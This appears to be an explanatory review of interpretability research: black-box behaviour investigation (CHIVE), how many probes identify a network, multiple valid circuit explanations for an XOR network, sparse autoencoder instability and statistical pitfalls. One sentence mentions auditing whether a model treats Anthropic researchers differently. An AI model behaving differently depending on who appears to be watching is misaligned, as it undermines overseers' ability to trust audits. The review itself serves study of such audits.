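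*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE, a system that finds unexpected behaviour and investigates its causes using only a model's inputs and outputs. It samples 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and a second language model looks for unexpected behaviour in them. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The original names had apparently caused the error. A complete investigation like this costs about one or two dollars.

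Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such investigations to test whether access to a model's internals helps an AI predict the model's behaviour. The predictor read a conversation and judged whether a proposed edit would change that behaviour. It did no better when it could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, or a system that describes activations in words. The result held for two models under study and three families of predictor.

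The descriptions of the activations usually mentioned both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour came with an explicit statement of the causal link. The predictor could read activations but not change them, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit from interventions. CHIVE starts from behaviour that appears in its sample, so it would probably miss the one-in-a-million case too.

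### How many fewer queries?

Mathematics gives a clearer answer for networks whose architecture is known. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, studied how many inputs, which they call probes, are enough to distinguish a network from every other network with the same architecture. For networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, they proved that 2q + 1 probes of the output are enough, where q is the number of parameters. Nearly any choice of probes will do. (Strictly, the functions must be analytic, which is a stronger condition than smoothness.)

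If the hidden activations are visible, the number of probes only has to exceed the width of the widest layer. For example, a tanh network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output has 11,301 parameters. The guarantee for outputs alone requires 22,603 probes, but with hidden activations, 101 are enough for almost every such network.

The smaller number comes from solving for each layer separately. A unit in the second hidden layer has 101 unknowns, which are its 100 incoming weights and its bias. Each probe gives the unit's inputs and output. Undoing the tanh turns these into one linear equation, so 101 probes give enough equations. The same probes work for every unit in the network.

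Under the two guarantees, probing the hidden activations determines the weights themselves, including which unit is which, while probing the outputs determines only the function, which stays the same when the units are reordered.

A set of 22,603 probes can determine a whole function, even though 100,000 random queries would probably miss a rare behaviour. This is possible because an analytic function cannot change in one region and stay exactly the same in another. A rare behaviour therefore affects the outputs almost everywhere, but the effects may be far too small to show up after the outputs are rounded.

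Sarangi and colleagues proved that no finite set of output probes can identify every ReLU network, because three hidden units can always make a spike that fits between the probes. Random probes can still guarantee that two ReLU networks are close on average. In the paper's bounds, the number of probes grows with Lq ln q when only outputs are visible and with q ln q when hidden activations are visible too, where L is the number of layers. Seeing the hidden activations therefore reduces the number of probes by roughly a factor of L, if the constants in the two bounds are similar.

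These theorems are less useful to an outsider studying a language model. Under the general bound, the outsider would need 350 billion exact outputs from a model with 175 billion parameters, and would have to probe it with vectors of real numbers instead of typed words. Sarangi and colleagues prove a smaller bound for stacks of attention layers with visible activations, but they leave out the feed-forward blocks and normalisation that real transformers contain.

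### One network, thousands of explanations

Knowing every weight does not by itself explain what a network is doing. Researchers usually want a simpler account, such as "this unit detects negation, and that one reverses the answer". In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests rule out all but one such account. The competing accounts all describe the same network, rather than networks with different internals and the same outputs.

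Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute the XOR of two bits. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations. One is to check that at least one bit is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first bit is 1 or only the second is. The researchers searched in two ways to find out which method the network used, and where.

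Méloux and colleagues first looked for where the network computes XOR. They tried removing units and connections, and found 85 circuits, which are parts of the network that still computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then labelled the units in each circuit with logical operations, such as AND and OR, and checked that the labels were consistent with the activations. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent sets of labels, which makes 45,543 labelled circuits.

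They also started from the method, taking two ways of computing XOR and looking for units whose activations could represent the intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed those activations and checked whether the output changed as the method predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each method. Explanations that passed this causal test therefore still gave conflicting accounts of how the network reached its answer.

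More units made the problem worse. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits can differ by only one connection. XOR also has only four possible inputs, which makes it easy for an explanation to fit. Networks trained to compute several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four operations. But a network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones also had many valid circuits, with 3,209 in its last few layers alone.

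### Which features are in the activations?

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Suppose a model's activation for a text is the sum of one vector for its language and another for its topic, with ten languages and ten topics. An autoencoder could reproduce every activation with 20 components, one for each language and topic, using two at a time. It could also do so with 100 components, one for each combination, such as French texts about cooking, using one at a time. The second solution is sparser. Whether "French" appears as a feature would depend on how many components the researcher allowed and how strongly the training favoured sparsity.

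Training a sparse autoencoder twice with the same settings can produce different components, because each run starts from random weights. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the known failure modes of sparse autoencoders, along with duplicated components and features that split into several. An autoencoder's components are therefore better treated as candidate features than as an inventory of what the model has learned.

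An investigator also has to decide which of thousands of candidate features to examine. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, point out that most methods for explaining features assume that someone has already picked one. Their system groups prompts by the activations they produce, then looks for components that are much more active in one group than in the others. It recovered groups of prompts that share a language. The approach is close to eggsyntax's hunch about clustering, except that it uses activations.

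Discovery still required testing. A language model screened the candidate components and kept 0.2% to 4.0% of them. For each component studied, the system also proposed explanations, wrote 12 prompts that should activate the component and 12 similar ones that should not, and revised the explanations that failed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a revised explanation beat the first one for 79% of components.

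### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to track the people's emotions. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If someone tests 1,000 unrelated measurements and accepts a 5% chance of a false positive on each, about 50 will look significant by chance.

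*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the internals of AI models has the same weakness and some deeper ones. In its example, BERT, an older language model, had random weights and processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activation patterns appeared to correlate with whether a sentence was positive, and a linear probe could also predict this with some success. The correlations would probably disappear after a standard correction. The probe's success is less surprising than it sounds, because even an untrained network passes on some information about which words it received. Other researchers have found plausible sparse autoencoder features, circuits and causal explanations in random networks.

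The paper concludes that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They should say beforehand which questions about the model it is meant to answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure its errors. They should also report their uncertainty and compare the result with stated alternatives, such as the same network with random weights or a partly trained version. If a probe finds sentiment equally well in the random network, its success is not evidence that the trained network learned to represent sentiment.

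Stating hypotheses and uncertainty does not remove the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found. *The Dead Salmons* distinguishes two sources of it. First, several explanations can fit the same observations, which is the basic difficulty with studying only inputs and outputs. Second, a network can contain several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the same behaviour. For example, if either of two units can make a classifier answer "negative", disabling only one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time might conclude that neither matters.

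Disabling both units would reveal the mistake. Well-chosen interventions like this can rule out many explanations, which is one reply to the pessimists. They require access to the internals, since an outsider can change only the inputs. But more than one explanation may survive, as all 159 matches in the XOR network had already passed a test of this kind. Méloux and colleagues also found that preferring the simplest explanation did not leave only one.

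Another reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate using different underlying quantities and still make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons* likewise judges explanations by how well they support prediction and control. For an auditor who wants to know whether a model will treat Anthropic researchers differently, any explanation that correctly predicts the model's answers may be enough.

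This reply holds only where the explanations make the same predictions. Two explanations that fit every input tested so far may predict different outputs for a new one, perhaps a rare but important one. If the auditor can find such an input and the model is deterministic, a single query will rule out at least one of the explanations.
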